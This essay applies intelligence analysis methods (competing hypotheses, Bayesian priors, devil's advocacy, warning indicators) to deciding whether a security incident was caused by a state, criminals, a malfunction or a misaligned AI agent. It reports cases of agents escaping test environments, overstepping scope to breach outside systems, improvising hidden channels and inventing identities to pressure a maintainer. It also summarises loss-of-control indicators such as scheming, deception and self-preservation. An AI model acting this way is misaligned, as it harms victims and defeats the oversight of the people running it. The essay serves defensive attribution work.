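# Structured analytic techniques, priors and the hostile-AI explanation for security incidents

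## The question, and the tools analysts bring to it

Attribution is the judgment of who or what caused an incident. In security work it usually starts from damage. Files have left a company's servers, or a water utility's control system has shut down, and nobody has claimed responsibility. Investigators collect logs, traces of malicious software and witness accounts, and then they or the intelligence analysts working with them choose among explanations. For decades there were three main ones: a government did it, criminals did it, or something broke. Now there is a fourth, that an AI system did it without being told to. Each explanation calls for a different response, and choosing the wrong one can mean blaming a country that wasn't involved or leaving the real cause running.

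Intelligence services have long faced the same kind of problem. To address it, they have developed structured analytic techniques, which are written, step-by-step procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning visible and less prone to bias.

### The four explanations

In a state operation, government agencies, or contractors and hackers under government direction, act for ends such as spying, sabotage or pressure on a rival. In a criminal operation, people act for their own ends, usually money. This category also includes a dismissed employee out for revenge or an activist who defaces a website, since no government set the aim. A malfunction is unintended, as when a disk fails, an engineer mistypes a setting, or a faulty update takes down thousands of machines at once.

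The AI hypothesis is the explanation that an AI system caused the incident without, or against, its operators' instructions. These systems are mostly AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps by themselves using software tools. Researchers call a system misaligned when its goals differ from the ones its developers or operators intended. A misaligned system need not be malicious. For example, an agent working on a legitimate task for a company might break into another firm's servers because a file there would help it finish, and this would fit the AI hypothesis.

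Incidents in which people use AI as a tool belong in other categories. If a gang tells an AI agent to rob a bank, the incident is a criminal operation even if the agent carries out every technical step alone, because the gang set the aim. If a ministry gives the order, it is a state operation. An analyst therefore has to find out where the aim came from, however much of the work the AI did, and this can stay unknown long after the technical details are clear. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", but the company, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

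The borders between these explanations are blurry in places. An outsider can hide instructions in a web page that an agent reads, and the agent may then follow them. That incident counts as a state or criminal operation because a person set the aim, even though the agent's own operator didn't ask for it. An agent that wipes a database because it misread a file name looks more like a malfunction than a system pursuing a goal, but no sharp line separates a series of errors from the pursuit of a goal. Analysts have to choose where to draw that line, and it helps if they record their choice.

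The AI hypothesis is also narrower than it may sound. It concerns loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot readily stop it. This is more serious than a case in which an agent acts outside its instructions but its operators notice and shut it off within minutes. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses a similar definition, built around the failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. It found that governments had no common framework for analysing such risks and no consensus on the best warning signs. An analyst testing the AI hypothesis therefore has no standard checklist to start from.

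### Where the structured techniques came from

Richards Heuer spent 24 years in CIA operations before he moved to the agency's analytic side in 1975. He began thinking about method because of the case of Yuri Nosenko, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, who had defected to the United States. According to the CIA's *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*, the agency's officers fought for a decade over whether Nosenko was genuine or a plant. One of them, Tennent Bagley, had compiled about a thousand pages of evidence against him. Heuer at first found it persuasive, but he was more persuaded when he later read the opposing case by Bruce Solie of the Office of Security. He came to think that both men had worked like lawyers, picking out whatever evidence suited the conclusions they wanted.

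Heuer's remedy was analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), in which analysts score each item of evidence against every explanation and favour the one with the least evidence against it. In an early case, US analysts believed that Libya had lost a chemical weapons capability in an accidental fire at its Rabta plant. An analyst who had just taken a course on deception that Heuer helped to teach used ACH to show that Libya had deceived them. The case is somewhat relevant to incidents with no obvious author, because a supposed malfunction turned out to be a state operation. But it is a single success, recalled by a colleague who admired Heuer, and it can't show how often the method works.

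*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles that Heuer wrote for CIA colleagues between 1978 and 1986. Drawing on cognitive psychology, he argues that people, including experts, handle complicated evidence with mental shortcuts that produce predictable errors. Knowing about an error doesn't make it go away, much as an optical illusion persists after someone has explained it. Heuer therefore advised analysts to break a problem into parts and write them down, so that they and others can inspect each part. Niemoczynski (2025) calls Heuer's work widely influential today in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, an article in a CIA publication.

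Structured analytic techniques spread after US agencies wrongly judged, before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, that the country had active programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The Wilson Center's *The WMD Commission Report* records examples given by Walter Slocombe, a member of the commission that investigated the error. Officials had reported rising activity in Iraq's chemical weapons programme because a certain type of truck was appearing in more photographs, but the United States had been taking more photographs by flying more surveillance missions. Analysts had also not asked what they would expect to see if Saddam Hussein had no such weapons. If they had, they might have noticed that a good part of their evidence would have looked much the same either way.

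Before the commission reported, Congress had already passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, which required the Director of National Intelligence to set up a process for ensuring that agencies conduct "alternative analysis", also known as red-team analysis, of their own conclusions where appropriate. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, whose public version dates from 2009, is a handbook of structured techniques for working analysts. Artner, Girven and Bruce describe the handbook's three families of techniques in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*. Diagnostic techniques, such as ACH, lay out assumptions and arguments. Contrarian techniques, such as devil's advocacy, challenge the prevailing view, and imaginative ones, such as brainstorming, are meant to produce new possibilities. Artner and his co-authors also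 found that the agencies had made little effort to check whether these techniques improve analysis.

The handbook is subordinate to a binding standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive was first issued in 2007 and replaced by *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It sets the rules for written analysis across the US intelligence agencies, including a fixed scale of probability words. Analysts must "identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses", which the directive treats as particularly important where "low probability events could produce high-impact results". An AI system attacking infrastructure on its own initiative seems to be such an event. However, the directive binds only the intelligence agencies and exempts purely law enforcement information. Private security firms, which are often the first to investigate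 a computer intrusion, are not required to follow it.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

A list of alternatives doesn't tell an analyst how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. Bayes' rule does, and its simplest version uses odds. Odds of 1 to 9 in favour of something mean one chance for it against nine chances against it, which is a probability of 1 in 10. In general, odds of *a* to *b* correspond to a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*). The rule is:

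$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The prior is the probability an analyst gives an explanation before considering the evidence in the case, and the prior odds are the ratio of two explanations' priors. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. The posterior is the probability the analyst gives an explanation after considering the evidence.

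Take a parcel that the courier has marked as delivered but that is not on the doorstep. Either a neighbour took it in or a thief has it. Of the last ten parcels that went missing on this street, neighbours turned out to have nine and a thief had taken one. That record is a base rate: how often a kind of cause has turned up among comparable past cases. It gives prior odds of theft of 1 to 9. Now the evidence. There is no note through the door. Thieves never leave one, so under theft the probability of finding no note is 1. Neighbours on this street leave a note three times out of four, so under the innocent explanation the probability is 1/4. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 1/4, or 4, and the posterior odds of theft are

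$$\frac{1}{9} \times 4 = \frac{4}{9}$$

or a probability of 4/13, about 31 percent. The missing note has quadrupled the odds of theft, and a neighbour is still more than twice as likely to have the parcel.

When more evidence comes in, the posterior odds become the new prior odds and are multiplied by the new item's likelihood ratio. Suppose the next-door neighbours on both sides report that they don't have the parcel, and that this would happen in only one innocent case out of ten, because they are nearly always the ones who take parcels in. The likelihood ratio is 10, the odds move to 40 to 9, and theft is now about 82 percent probable. But if the people further down the street are also the ones who forget to leave notes, the missing note was already some evidence that they had the parcel, and the second item deserves a ratio below 10. Most items in a real case overlap like this to some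 degree. Jack Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who worked on the agency's trials of Bayes' rule, discussed the problem as "nonindependence" in an article for his colleagues (*Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*).

The likelihood ratio also measures diagnosticity, or how well an item of evidence separates one explanation from another. A ratio of 1 means the item is useless for choosing between them, however striking it looks. Heuer gives the example of a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. The arithmetic is nearly the same with four explanations instead of two. The analyst multiplies each explanation's prior by the probability of the evidence under it, then rescales the four results so that they add up to 100 percent.

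People do this badly without help. Heuer gives the example of a pilot who reports that a Cambodian fighter attacked at twilight, in an area where 85 percent of the fighters are Vietnamese and 15 percent Cambodian. In tests, the pilot identified aircraft correctly 80 percent of the time. Many people answer that the probability that the attacker was Cambodian is 80 percent. But the prior odds that it was Cambodian are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 80 to 20, so the posterior odds are 12 to 17, a probability of 41 percent. Psychologists call this mistake the base-rate fallacy. People do much better when they see the base rate as causally relevant, for instance when they are told that Vietnamese fighters are responsible for 85 percent of harassment incidents in the area.

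People also make the opposite error, revising their odds too little in response to evidence. In *A Theorem for Prediction*, Zlotnick reports experiments at the University of Michigan in which volunteers read a scenario item by item and judged how strongly each item favoured war over peace. When those judgments together implied odds of 19 to 1 for war, the volunteers typically ended up at about 2 to 1, having started from roughly even odds.

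### Where the prior comes from

The parcel and fighter examples are easy because their base rates came from counts. Zlotnick's first article describes a harder case. In 1967 the CIA reanalyzed the months before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, using Bayes' rule to compare two hypotheses, that the Soviet Union would soon ship strategic missiles to Cuba and that it would not. The Soviet Union had never shipped such missiles to any foreign country, so the team had no base rate and postulated starting odds of 1 to 10 as of January 1962. The evidence then moved the odds to 1 to 3 by mid-September and to even by the end of the first week of October.

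The result depends on the starting odds of 1 to 10. The evidence up to October had multiplied the odds by ten. Had the team started at 1 to 100, which would not have been absurd for an unprecedented act, the same evidence would have left them at 1 to 10 just before the crisis broke. Zlotnick saw this difficulty. Enough evidence will eventually correct a poor starting guess, but intelligence analysts seldom have many separate items of evidence, so the guess largely determines the answer. He thought the best an analyst can do in that position may be to report how far the evidence has shifted the odds.

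None of the eight steps in ACH has analysts estimate how probable each explanation was before the incident. Heuer lets analysts list their assumptions alongside the evidence, and he suggests that they may sometimes want to write down the probability of seeing each item if a given hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule needs those probabilities as well as the starting odds. Heuer explains base rates four chapters later in the same book, but he never connects them to the procedure. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, warn that ACH may therefore be prone to base-rate neglect, and that its results will differ from those of Bayes' rule when some explanations start out far more probable than others.

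Omitting the prior may do little harm when the choice is between two rival states with similar records, but it can decide the result when one hypothesis is a hostile AI. Investigators have decades of state and criminal intrusions to count, and a great many malfunctions. The record of AI systems acting on their own was close to empty until the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which Fortune (2026) called the first significant autonomous AI hack. An analyst who reads an empty record as a prior of zero can never arrive at the AI hypothesis, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. It is also a mistake to follow ACH to the letter and set no prior, because that treats something with hardly any precedent as though it were as common as ransomware.

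## Getting an unlikely explanation onto the list

Bayes' rule and ACH both start from an existing list of explanations. An analyst who leaves the AI hypothesis off that list gives it a prior of zero without deciding to, and no later step will put it back. Heuer writes in the chapter of his book titled *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* that people who don't generate the correct hypothesis won't get the correct answer, and that psychologists have found people rather poor at thinking of all the possibilities. According to *RT Handbook v6*, a US Army manual for red teams (groups that challenge their own side's plans and judgments), analysts seldom have a full set of explanations at the start of a project.

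Analysts usually stop looking too early, once they find that the evidence fits the explanation that seems most likely. Heuer calls this habit "satisficing", a term borrowed from decision research. For example, stolen passwords and copied files fit a criminal gang very well, but they also fit a foreign intelligence service or an AI agent.

The wording of the question can also shorten the list. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a companion to the CIA handbook of the same name, gives "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" as an example of a question with its answer built in. "Which government broke into our servers?" has the same flaw, so "How did these files leave our servers?" is a better question.

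A worked example in the CIA handbook covers the nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Its matrix has four candidates: a "kooky cult", a terrorist group, a political movement and a criminal group. The example was written after the cult was known to be responsible, so it was easy to list a cult. Analysts in the first days after an attack don't have that knowledge.

### Unproven is different from disproved

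Heuer's remedy is to separate generating hypotheses from judging them. A group of people with different backgrounds lists every possibility, however remote, before anyone discusses which ones deserve detailed work. When the group starts to cut the list, Heuer wants it to distinguish disproved explanations, which there is positive evidence against, from unproven ones, which only lack evidence in their favor. Analysts who drop an unproven explanation early will not look for the evidence that might have supported it.

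His standard example is deception. If an opponent has planned a deception well, analysts should not expect to find signs of it, so the absence of signs is a poor reason to rule it out. The same is often true of the AI hypothesis, at least from the victim's side, because the records that would settle the matter may be held by a company that the victim has never dealt with and that has not yet noticed anything.

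This rule could keep any explanation on the list forever, however fanciful, but Heuer lets analysts drop an unproven one after a systematic search for evidence has turned up nothing. For the AI hypothesis, that would mean at least asking the main developers, and any firm whose agents had access to the victim's systems, what their agents were doing at the time.

It isn't always clear when a hypothesis has been disproved. Niemoczynski criticises the version of ACH taught by Randolph Pherson, Heuer's later co-author, in which one or a few compelling inconsistent items are enough to discard a hypothesis. In security work, such an item can be false. Intruders plant misleading comments in code, and a ransom note doesn't rule out an AI agent, since an agent can write one. Niemoczynski prefers the approach of the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who thought investigators should take up a hypothesis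 "on probation" if its truth would make the observed facts unsurprising. That seems about the right standard for adding a hypothesis to the list. The AI-agent hypothesis meets it for most network intrusions, but not for a fire in a transformer that has no network connection.

Heuer does not set a correct number of explanations to consider. He suggests including more when uncertainty is greater or when the conclusion would have a larger effect on policy. He warns that more than seven may be unmanageable, in which case he would group some for a first pass.

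### Dividing up the possibilities

For the probabilities to add up to 100 percent, the explanations must exclude one another and cover every case, so the four explanations introduced earlier need two changes. The AI hypothesis splits in two, because an agent that escapes from a developer's test and an agent that oversteps in a customer's office leave records in different places. The list also needs a catch-all category for causes nobody has thought of.

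| Explanation | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| State operation | A government set the aim. Its people did the work by hand, or AI tools did some or most of it. |
| Criminal operation | People acting for their own ends set the aim, with or without AI tools. |
| AI agent escaping a test | Nobody aimed at the victim. An agent in training or under evaluation got out of the environment meant to contain it. |
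| AI agent exceeding its task | Nobody aimed at the victim. An agent in ordinary use went beyond what its operator asked for. |
| Malfunction | Nobody aimed at the victim, and no agent caused the damage in pursuit of a task. Something broke, or somebody made a mistake. |
| Remainder | None of the above. |

The rows exclude one another if analysts take the questions in a fixed order. They first ask whether a person intended the intrusion or damage. If so, the case belongs in one of the first two rows, however much of the work an AI did. If not, they ask whether an AI agent caused it while pursuing some task. The case counts as a malfunction only if the answer to both questions is no. Some incidents will still have two causes, as when a faulty update creates a vulnerability and a gang exploits it. It's usually better to treat those as two events and attribute each separately.

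Analysts can also split the first two rows by whether the attackers used AI, but they should have a reason. Heuer advises rewording the list once the evidence is in, and combining two hypotheses if little or no evidence distinguishes them. A victim who can't tell a gang typing commands from a gang supervising an agent gains little from giving each its own row.

Including the remainder can change which explanation is most probable. Suppose a team gives criminals a prior of 45 percent, a state 30 percent, a malfunction 20 percent and the remainder 5 percent, and has not thought of AI agents. The team then finds strange evidence that it judges would turn up in 2 percent of criminal cases, 1 percent of state cases and 0.5 percent of malfunctions. Multiplying each prior by the matching figure gives 0.009 for criminals, 0.003 for a state and 0.001 for a malfunction. With no remainder on the list,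 the probability of criminals is 0.009/0.013, or 69 percent. If an unlisted cause would produce such evidence 30 percent of the time, the figure for the remainder is 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015, and its probability is 0.015/0.028, or 54 percent.

The 30 percent has to be a guess, because nobody can say how probable the evidence is under a cause that nobody has described. The arithmetic therefore can't establish that an unknown cause is responsible, but it can show that every explanation on the list fits the evidence badly. That is a good reason for the team to stop scoring the explanations it has and go back to listing new ones.

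### How the wording of the list moves the numbers

Two lists can cover exactly the same possibilities and still lead people to different probabilities. The leading account of why is Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), which treats judged probability as attaching to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description calls up a certain amount of support in a person's mind, and the judged probability of hypothesis *A* against an alternative *B* is

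$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

where *s* is the support for each. In the theory's terms, "natural causes" is an implicit disjunction, a category that doesn't list its members, and "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" is an explicit one. As Brenner and Koehler explain, unpacking an implicit disjunction into its components yields greater support. People therefore give a higher probability to the longer phrase, although both phrases cover the same deaths.

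Applied to an incident with no obvious author, the effect works in both directions. Say that "an AI system did it" has a support of 1 in an analyst's mind and "something else did it" has 9, which makes the judged probability of AI 10 percent. Now describe the first as "an agent escaped from a developer's test, or a firm's coding agent overstepped, or some other AI system did it". If that raises the support to 2, the probability becomes 2/11, or 18 percent. Unpack the other side instead, into foreign intelligence services, ransomware gangs, angry former employees, bad updates and so on, and its support might rise from 9 to 15. AI then falls to 1/16, about 6 percent. No evidence has changed. (The support figures are invented, and the real shifts could be smaller or larger.)

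When people in Tversky and Koehler's experiments judged one hypothesis against its opposite, the two probabilities added up to about 100 percent. When they judged more than two hypotheses separately, the total tended to exceed 100. This suggests that a specialist in AI or Russian espionage who assesses only the hypothesis in their own field will tend to give it too high a probability. The excess was smaller when people judged frequencies, so it may help to ask how many of 100 incidents like this one would have a given cause.

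Unpacking a category doesn't always raise the probability people assign to it. In some later experiments, people who saw a category spelled out with atypical examples judged it less probable than before. Some analysts could well find an escape from a developer's test atypical enough to have this effect.

The number of rows on the list also affects the probability an analyst states for each hypothesis. One model, supported by experiments, treats that probability as a weighted average of the support for the hypothesis and an equal share for every row. If an analyst's considered view is that AI has a 2 percent chance, and the equal share has a weight of one fifth, the stated probability on a two-row list of "AI" and "not AI" is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 50, or 11.6 percent. With only one row for AI, it falls to 6.6 percent on a four-row list and 4.1 percent on an eight-row list. For a hypothesis that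 starts this low, the layout of the form can matter more than a good deal of evidence. A team can partly protect against this by settling the rows before anyone gives a number and by having a second group use a list divided differently. If the two groups disagree about AI, some of the difference probably comes from the lists.

### Is misaligned AI a category of its own?

Some people object to having separate rows for AI at all. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, an essay by Eryk Salvaggio on the Hugging Face intrusion, argues that talk of "rogue" AI hides decisions that people made. OpenAI was testing its models on 898 hacking puzzles and had switched off the models' safety mechanisms. No model had ever solved 198 of the puzzles, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents ended up discussing with one another came from that set. A server that fetched software packages for the models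 gave them an indirect route to the internet, and nobody was monitoring the run. Salvaggio also objects to describing the agents as 1,200 conspirators, since they were mostly copies of one model and copies can all make the same mistake.

On this view, an analyst should file the incident under negligence, or perhaps under malfunction, because the system was built to find exploits and did so. As a judgment about responsibility, negligence has a strong case. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) takes the loss-of-control risk much more seriously than Salvaggio does. It still found that in each of three sets of incidents that summer, some safety filters were off, nobody was watching in real time, and there was some path to the internet.

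Negligence can't be a separate explanation on this list, because it can be true alongside the others. A company that leaves a server unpatched is negligent whether a gang, a government or an AI agent gets in. An attribution report can say both that an AI agent broke in and that its developer was careless, because who caused an incident is a separate question from who should answer for it.

It is harder to decide whether to classify such cases as malfunctions. The best reason not to is that, unlike a failed disk, a system pursuing a task adapts when something blocks it. The Institute for Security and Technology, drawing on Hugging Face's reconstruction, describes roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, including a communication channel that the agent improvised from public file-sharing services. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published a line of one agent's reasoning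 about its limits: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." The agent then decided to continue. Salvaggio would reply that this text comes from training that rewards long searches for an answer, and that there is no mind behind it. That may be right, but the category only requires behaviour that keeps working around obstacles towards a goal, because such behaviour leaves different traces from those of a broken part.

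A hostile AI also calls for a different response than an accident does. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates accidental loss of control, which arises from how systems interact or how far people depend on them, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system intentionally works to undermine human control. For accidental cases the paper recommends circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs like the ones that halt trading on a stock exchange, because breaking the connections stops the trouble. An adversarial system adapts to the response and may leave dormant copies of itself, so the paper recommends a planned series of escalating measures and warns against relaxing containment before the threat is gone. The framework covers only catastrophes in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and the incidents of summer 2026 fell far short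 of that. Part of the reasoning still holds at a smaller scale, since restarting a crashed server may fix a malfunction but does little about an agent that is running somewhere else and holds valid passwords.

Some cases are borderline however the categories are defined. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the access on. In one incident Claude reasoned that its plan would be a real attack, and "not okay", if the internet was real, but then concluded that the environment was staged. One analyst could call this a malfunction in the test setup, and another could call it an agent escaping a test. Under the ordered questions above, it belongs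 with the AI agents because an agent pursuing a task caused the intrusion and nobody intended it.

### Challenging the assumption that a person is in charge

Brainstorming can put an AI agent on the list of possible explanations, but analysts may then give it no serious thought. Several techniques are designed to prevent this.

The quickest technique is the key assumptions check, which takes an hour or two. In the *RT Handbook v6* version, a team writes down its current view, lists every premise that must hold for the view to be valid, asks why each must be true and whether it holds under all conditions, and keeps only those the view can't do without. In most intrusion cases, one premise is that a person is directing the operation. The manual's questions suit this premise well. They include what explains the team's confidence in it, whether it could have been true in the past but is less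 so now, and whether the conclusion changes if it is wrong. For decades the assumption was so safe that nobody needed to state it. If it fails now, there may be no one to negotiate with, deter or arrest. The technique's weakness is that people hold their deepest assumptions unconsciously, so a team whose members all share one may never write it down. Including an outsider in the discussion probably helps more than lengthening the checklist.

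In devil's advocacy, a team assigns someone to attack an assumption it has already noticed. NATO's *AltA Handbook* (2023), a guide to alternative analysis, has the advocate study the prevailing argument, pick a vulnerable-looking assumption, check its supporting evidence for errors, gaps and possible deception, and then present whatever contradicts the group's view. Here the advocate would make the best case that no person was directing the intrusion.

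US intelligence considered making devil's advocacy permanent after it failed to foresee the attack by Egypt and Syria on Israel in October 1973. Marchio (2023) describes the effort in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wanted an automatic challenge to the consensus, and his staff interviewed senior managers about how to provide one. Most opposed the idea. Some said the role pushes its holder towards ever more extreme positions, partly because everybody knows it is an act. Others asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a dissent that the agencies did not believe. A compromise drafted in February 1975 would have limited advocates to papers of unusual significance, clearly controversial ones, and ones in which a mistake could do great damage. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on it. The third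 condition is still a sensible one for attribution, because blaming a nuclear-armed state for something a runaway program did could do great damage.

NATO also warns that a group may listen politely to its devil's advocate, become convinced that it has considered every view, and commit more firmly to a bad decision.

Team A/Team B analysis assigns more people to the dissenting view. Two teams each build the best case for a rival hypothesis, present it to a neutral jury and question each other, and the jury recommends what to do next. NATO suggests placing people on the side they don't normally support. The name comes from a 1976 exercise in which outside experts competed with government analysts in three contests over Soviet strategic forces. The contests on air defence and missile accuracy were constructive, according to Marchio, but the outside team on Soviet objectives wrote a long polemic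 that soon leaked. Heuer said the name brought to mind "predictable failure and entrenched warfare between long-term adversaries".

The two-team format also fits poorly when an incident has no obvious author, because the list has at least four explanations and two teams can defend only two of them. If one team argues for a hostile state and the other for an AI agent, nobody argues for a ransomware gang or a faulty update. Each team is also told to collect whatever helps its case, which is what troubled Heuer about the two men who fought over Nosenko. The format makes more sense late in an investigation, when only two explanations are left.

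"What if?" analysis sets aside the question of probability. The analyst assumes that the event has happened, works backwards to what must have occurred at each stage, and turns those stages into signs to look for. If an AI agent did break in, for example, then somebody was running it and paying for the computing power. It had a task, and the victim had something useful for it. It also found a way out of wherever it was supposed to stay. Each of these implies a record that investigators can request, so an hour of this work can produce a list of phone calls to make. High-impact/low-probability analysis is similar. The analyst concedes that the event is unlikely, explains why its consequences would be serious, and works through scenarios that colleagues might otherwise dismiss.

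NATO notes that "What if?" analysis takes a lot of time and that its results are highly uncertain. Support theory suggests a worse drawback, which is that working out a detailed pathway unpacks the hypothesis, so analysts will probably find it more believable afterwards, whether or not they have learned anything about the case. Neither technique yields a probability, and a team should treat their results as leads.

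### Watching for warning signs in advance

The techniques described so far start with a judgment to challenge. In indicators and warning, a method US intelligence developed during the Cold War to anticipate attacks, analysts instead list in advance what they would expect to see if a threat were developing, then watch for it. *RT Handbook v6* recommends a separate list for each hypothesis and, in some cases, a second list of signs that the hypothesized event is not happening. It also warns that an adversary may have planted some of the information analysts used to draw up their lists.

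Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapted the method to AI for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, in February 2026. They distinguish an indicator, a behaviour that would be worrying if it appeared, from an indication, a documented case of it. There are seven indicators:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to be aligned
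- manipulation of vulnerable users, operators or other AI systems
- deception, or systematically creating false beliefs
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown or correction
- unauthorised resource acquisition, such as gaining access to networks, permissions or data beyond set limits
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training
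- model and behaviour drift, the gradual loss of safe behaviour after deployment

The documented cases then determine a warning level.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several real incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system; growing frequency or sophistication |
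| 4, severe | Widespread real incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, correction ineffective, harm at scale |

Six months later the Institute for Security and Technology applied the scheme to the summer's incidents. It identified unauthorised resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation in the Hugging Face case, and unauthorised resource acquisition again in Anthropic's three incidents. It was most worried by a case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had recorded 17 unsanctioned actions by agents during its own cyber tests. In that case, an agent had tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and had invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. The Institute for Security and Technology classified the case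 as unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation together.

The think tank rated all of this Level 2 because the behaviour had reached real systems and the incidents converged on one indicator. Its criteria could also support other levels. Two indicators in one system is a mark of Level 3, which the Hugging Face case meets, and three in a single case is a mark of Level 4. But every one of these agents was under test at the time, so someone could argue for Level 1. The February scheme joins many of its criteria with "and/or" and doesn't make clear how many a case must satisfy. I think Level 2 is defensible as an overall impression, but a different team using the same table could easily have chosen Level 3 or 4, and a policymaker who sees only the number won't know that.

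The levels have a narrower use in attribution. They summarise cases in which people already know that an AI system was responsible, so a rising level is a reason to take the AI rows more seriously in general, but it isn't evidence of who broke into a particular server. Many of the signs are visible only to whoever runs the system. A developer can compare a model's written reasoning with its actions, or notice that it behaves differently when it seems to detect that it is being tested. The victim sees unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permissions and outgoing data transfers, all of which a human intruder also causes.

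## Evidence that could separate an AI agent from people and faults

Investigators have spent decades tracing intruders they can't see, but they developed their methods to find out which people were responsible. They start with the servers, internet addresses and accounts behind an intrusion, because groups tend to reuse them. Custom malware found in two cases suggests that the same people wrote or shared it. Habits such as working hours and recurring mistakes also help, and motive narrows the suspects to those who would want the particular files involved.

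All of these clues weaken when software chooses its methods as it runs. An agent can write the tools it needs for each job, so two intrusions by the same model may share no code or servers. It has no colleagues or home country, and its motive may be only a task that somebody gave it for another purpose. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reports that one experienced investigator compared this with meeting a new hacking group backed by Russia. Analysts can draw on decades of writing about what Russia wants even if the group is unfamiliar, but they have nothing similar for a runaway agent, which the investigator called "a decontextualised threat".

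### A profile of a non-human intruder

The AI Governance Taskforce, a research programme at Arcadia Impact, published *Signals in the Noise* in June 2026. Its five authors spent twelve weeks studying whether outsiders could detect an AI system operating beyond human control. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 practitioners, including security engineers, people who deploy advanced models, investigators of human rights abuses and AI safety researchers.

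They described such a system using the Diamond Model, a 2013 framework for analysing computer intrusions. Its four corners are the adversary, its capability (skills and tools), the infrastructure it uses, and the victim. Analysts fill in the corners they know and leave the others blank. They can then work from one corner to the next, for example from a server's address to other victims of whoever was using that server.

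The first profile is of an agent that escapes its developer and gathers resources. The adversary corner holds a model and perhaps copies of it. An agent has no associates to question, but early on investigators can trace its lineage, meaning the lab that built it, the training that shaped it and the setting it was running in. This gets harder once the agent has its own infrastructure, which consists of computing power, access to a model provider and a way to pay for them. Its victims are whoever has something it can use, so asking who would want to harm this company may not help investigators.

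The second profile is an agent that the organisation itself installed and that drifts beyond its purpose. The Diamond Model fits this profile badly because nobody broke in, the operator is also the victim, and everyone knows which system is running, though they may not realise that anything is wrong.

The study lists 12 observable traces and rates each for feasibility (how reliably an analyst could detect it today) and value (how much an analyst would learn from it). The last column of this table, which isn't from the study, gives the question that each trace mainly helps answer: whether an agent was operating, or whether anyone was directing it.

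| Trace | Feasibility | Value | Mainly helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' transcripts of AI systems disobeying or manipulating people | High | High | Direction |
| Output far beyond what the task needs, or great skill spent on a trivial aim | High | High | Agent |
| Network traffic to the companies that run AI models | Medium | High | Agent |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is really doing | Medium | High | Direction |
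| Unexpected outside connections, or copies spreading across servers | Low (high with regulatory access) | High | Agent |
| Purchasing records, budgets and filings that show an institution drifting | High | Medium | Background |
| Activity in public code repositories, including leaked keys | High | Medium | Agent |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium | Background |
| Security standards of the companies that supply agents | Medium | Medium | Background |
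| Recurring choices of domain name, cloud provider or wording | Medium | Medium | Agent |
| Odd decisions, or a whole attack carried out without outside help | Medium | Medium | Agent |
| Continuous activity at an inhuman pace | Medium | Low | Agent |

The ratings for behaviour rest on only three of the interviewees: a cybersecurity professional, a researcher who models threats and an AI safety researcher. All three thought an intruder's output was the best guide to whether it was a person or an AI agent. People have limited time and energy, so they tend to stop once they have what they came for. For instance, a person falsifying accounts would change particular numbers, whereas an agent might rewrite the database's whole history. The other sign they favoured was a mismatch between skill and aim. Skill at the level of a national intelligence service has always been scarce, and an organisation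 that has it would not normally use it on a trivial or barely defended target.

I think the study rates both signs too highly for use in attribution. An analyst has to know what the intruder wanted to judge whether an effort is out of proportion, and that is often unknown when an incident has no obvious author. Spies copy far more than they need and sometimes break into an unimportant company because it is connected to an important one. The cybersecurity professional's example of excess was also hypothetical.

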